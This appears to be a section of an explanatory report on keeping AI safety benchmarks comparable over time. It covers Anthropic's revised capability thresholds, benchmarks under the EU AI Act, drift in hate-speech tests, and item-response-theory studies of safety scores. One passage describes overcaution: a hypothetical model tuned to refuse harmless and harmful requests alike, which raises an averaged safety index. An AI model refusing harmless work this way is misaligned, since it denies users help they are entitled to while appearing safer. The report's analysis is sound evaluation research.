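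An imprecise link between two versions of a test is good enough when every score is far from the threshold. Anthropic had this easier case when it updated the software for a virology test. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.59 on the old version and 0.55 on the new one, while Mythos 5 went from 0.56 to 0.59, so their ranking reversed. But on both versions, both models scored well above 0.221, the human expert average that Anthropic used as its threshold for a notable result.

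Anthropic was also careful about changing how it scores a test in which models design RNA sequences. It found two new scoring methods that separated recent models better than the old methods did. It reports the new scores but still applies its limits to the old ones, so that the results remain consistent with earlier system cards.

Anthropic was less careful with CoBench. It had said that a model able to replace its researchers should score at least 85%, and then added problems to the test. It acknowledged that the new scores were not directly comparable with those in its August risk report, but thought the additions had little effect. It could have avoided the doubt by also reporting scores on the original problems.

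A limit described in words doesn't depend on any one test, but a company can rewrite it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists new definitions of the company's limits for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the weapons limit used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people trying to make such weapons. It now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. The risk report says Anthropic's models may provide significant help but don't meet the new definition.

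In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz expects AI companies to change a limit whenever a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. Sometimes that would be reasonable, since the limit may have been poorly worded. But the company that wants to release the model also decides whether crossing the limit is harmless. A frozen test would make such a change easier to notice, though only somebody outside the company could stop it.

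### Tests written into regulation

Benchmarks are beginning to have legal consequences. Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues explain in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* that, under the EU's AI Act, benchmarks are expected to inform the requirements for the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity of high-risk systems. Benchmarks will also help determine which general-purpose models pose a "systemic risk". The first two drafts of the EU's code of practice, which sets out how developers of general-purpose models can follow the Act, named benchmarks as one way to assess systemic risks.

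A revised benchmark could therefore change a model's legal status without any change in the model. EPA had a similar worry about D7575, the solvent-free test for oil and grease. But if a law permanently named one version, developers would soon be required to pass a test that every model passes.

A regulator could avoid both problems by stating the test's purpose in the rule and keeping a separate list of approved versions with start and end dates. Developers would run the old and new versions during an overlap period. Official lists of retired benchmarks would also help, but developers would still need to know which version to use instead.

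The rule would also have to cover the rest of the protocol. Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026) point out in *Model cards...collect ‘em all?* that AI companies may use different versions, tools or settings even when they report the same benchmark.

### How hate speech outgrows a fixed test

The subject of a safety test can change even if models never learn the test. In Britain, *gammon* used to mean only a kind of ham but has since become a political insult as well. Suppose a hate speech test written before that change includes several harmless sentences about gammon. A model that always treats the word as food would get full marks on those sentences every year. Its scores would remain comparable, but the model would miss the word's use as an insult.

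Fixed lists of offensive words have a related weakness. *HALTT* (2026) notes that most of them do not record how a word's meanings change over time or separate its offensive senses from its innocent ones. It cites a study in which up to 76% of the posts that keyword matching flagged as hate speech were false alarms.

*Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 20 language models detect hateful Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022. It measured this with the F1 score, which combines the share of hateful posts that a model flags with the share of its flagged posts that are hateful. GPT-4o, the best model overall, scored 0.76 on hateful posts from 2017 and 0.60 on those from 2022. Di Bonaventura and colleagues suggest that models rely too much on older associations between words and so miss newer ones.

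Changing language may explain only a small part of that fall, though. Another model, FLAN-T5-small, never caught a hateful post, yet its F1 score on harmless posts rose from 0.67 to 0.83. A model that calls every post harmless gets

$$F_1=\frac{2p}{1+p}$$

where $p$ is the share of posts that really are harmless. By this formula, that share rose from about 50% in the 2017 sample to 71% in the 2022 sample. When hateful posts are rarer, a larger share of a model's alarms are false, which lowers its F1 score on hateful posts. If GPT-4o had kept catching the same share of hateful posts and wrongly flagging the same share of harmless ones, its score would still have fallen to about 0.63.

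A second experiment gives cleaner evidence because it kept the meaning of each sentence the same. The researchers replaced one word in each of 341 sentences with a newly coined term. Six of the 20 models changed their verdict on more than 10% of the sentences, and GPT-4o did so on 9%.

Di Bonaventura and colleagues also compared the models' rankings on these experiments with their rankings on four fixed hate speech tests. The correlations ranged from −0.31 to 0.19, while the fixed tests correlated with one another at 0.36 on average. Results on the fixed tests therefore poorly predicted how well a model handled changing language. But with so few models, all eight 90% confidence intervals included zero, so the data don't show that models with better results on fixed tests do worse on new language.

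Maintainers could keep the old posts to track the trend and add a new sample every year. They could also have people relabel the old posts by current standards, then rescore the models' stored answers. If a score falls after relabelling, people's judgement of the same words has changed. If a model does well on the relabelled old posts but badly on the new sample, the problem is more likely to be new vocabulary or new targets.

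Another way to keep an old test relevant is to update the weight given to each kind of request. Yu and colleagues estimate how often users would get a harmful answer as

$$\text{harmful answers per request}=(1-\text{refusal rate})\times\text{share of requests of that kind}$$

Claude 3 Haiku refused 95.1% of the hateful or toxic requests in one benchmark, and such requests made up 0.14% of a large collection of real conversations. The formula gives about 7 harmful answers in every 100,000 requests. If hateful requests became three times as common, the estimate would rise to 21 with no change in the refusal rate.

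This works only for kinds of harm that the benchmark already covers, because more accurate weights cannot make up for missing questions. Of the benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, 81% tested only for known risks, such as familiar ways of tricking a model into answering.

### Can safety be placed on a single scale?

Evaluators could link old and new safety tests much more easily if they all measured one property. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) treats safety as one property. It applies the item response formula with a safe answer in place of a correct one, and gives each model a single "latent safety ability".

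*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* tested whether one scale was enough for eight safety benchmarks. The researchers estimated each model's ability on each benchmark separately, then looked for a smaller set of underlying tendencies that could explain the results.

| Underlying tendencies | Differences between models explained |
|---|---|
| One | 47% |
| Two | 69% |
| Three | 77% |

The researchers settled on three tendencies, which they call refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, because a single tendency fitted the data poorly. Strictness and truthfulness had a correlation of only 0.01, so knowing how strictly a model refuses is of very little use for predicting how truthful it is. The correlation between strictness and contextual harm was 0.65.

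Some of the benchmarks favour opposite behaviour. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench reward refusing harmful requests, while OR-Bench-Hard rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful. Models that did well on the first two tended to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard, with correlations between −0.67 and −0.77.

An average of such tests can make indiscriminate refusal look like progress. Suppose an index averages three tests of refusing harmful requests and one of answering harmless requests. A developer makes its model refuse more requests of both kinds, which raises each of the three refusal scores by 10 points and lowers the fourth score by 20. The index rises by 2.5 points, though many users would find the model worse.

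Maintainers may still be able to link tests of the same tendency. Models' abilities on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench had a correlation of 0.89, so results on one account for about 79% of the variation in results on the other. That is probably enough to continue a broad trend if one test replaces the other, but not to decide whether a particular model has crossed a limit. Linking HarmBench to TruthfulQA, the main test of truthfulness, would make little sense because they measure different tendencies.

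The number of tendencies is uncertain. The analysis used 134 models, and one version of the statistical check supported two tendencies instead of three. The researchers also say that their names for the tendencies summarise patterns in the data and are not validated properties. Because the study compared many models on one set of tests, it can't show whether the same tendencies will explain the behaviour of later models.

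### Who keeps a safety test up to date?

*Between Rigor and Reality* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with five people who had developed safety benchmarks, four of whom then worked in industry. Participants were often unsure whether anyone used their benchmarks. One had put a benchmark on a popular website and presented it at a conference, but never learned whether other developers had adopted it. The developer had planned to keep improving it but gave up for lack of feedback.

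Only one of the five developers regularly updated a benchmark. That developer estimated an expiry date for each set of questions, assuming models would learn any question soon after its publication. The others had not updated theirs since publication and had no plans to, because of the cost or because nobody rewarded the work.

Industry participants said they did not use published benchmarks to judge their own products. They preferred internal tests that drew on users' complaints, records of real conversations and deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave. Such tests can quickly cover new kinds of harm, but outsiders rarely see them.

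Five interviews can show that some people hold these views, but they can't establish how common the views are. Li and colleagues found the interviewees mainly through their own contacts and social media, so the five were not a random sample. Even if they had been, finding that one of them updated a benchmark would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 0.5% to 72%. The preference for internal tests also isn't universal, since Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.1 includes published tests such as ExploitGym alongside the company's own.

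Li and colleagues suggest that a standards body such as NIST could collect information about who uses which benchmarks and share it with the benchmarks' maintainers. They see NIST AI 800-2, the agency's draft guide to automated benchmark tests of language models, as a sign of growing interest. With this information, the discouraged developer would have known whether the benchmark was worth maintaining, and a regulator would know which companies still relied on an outdated version.
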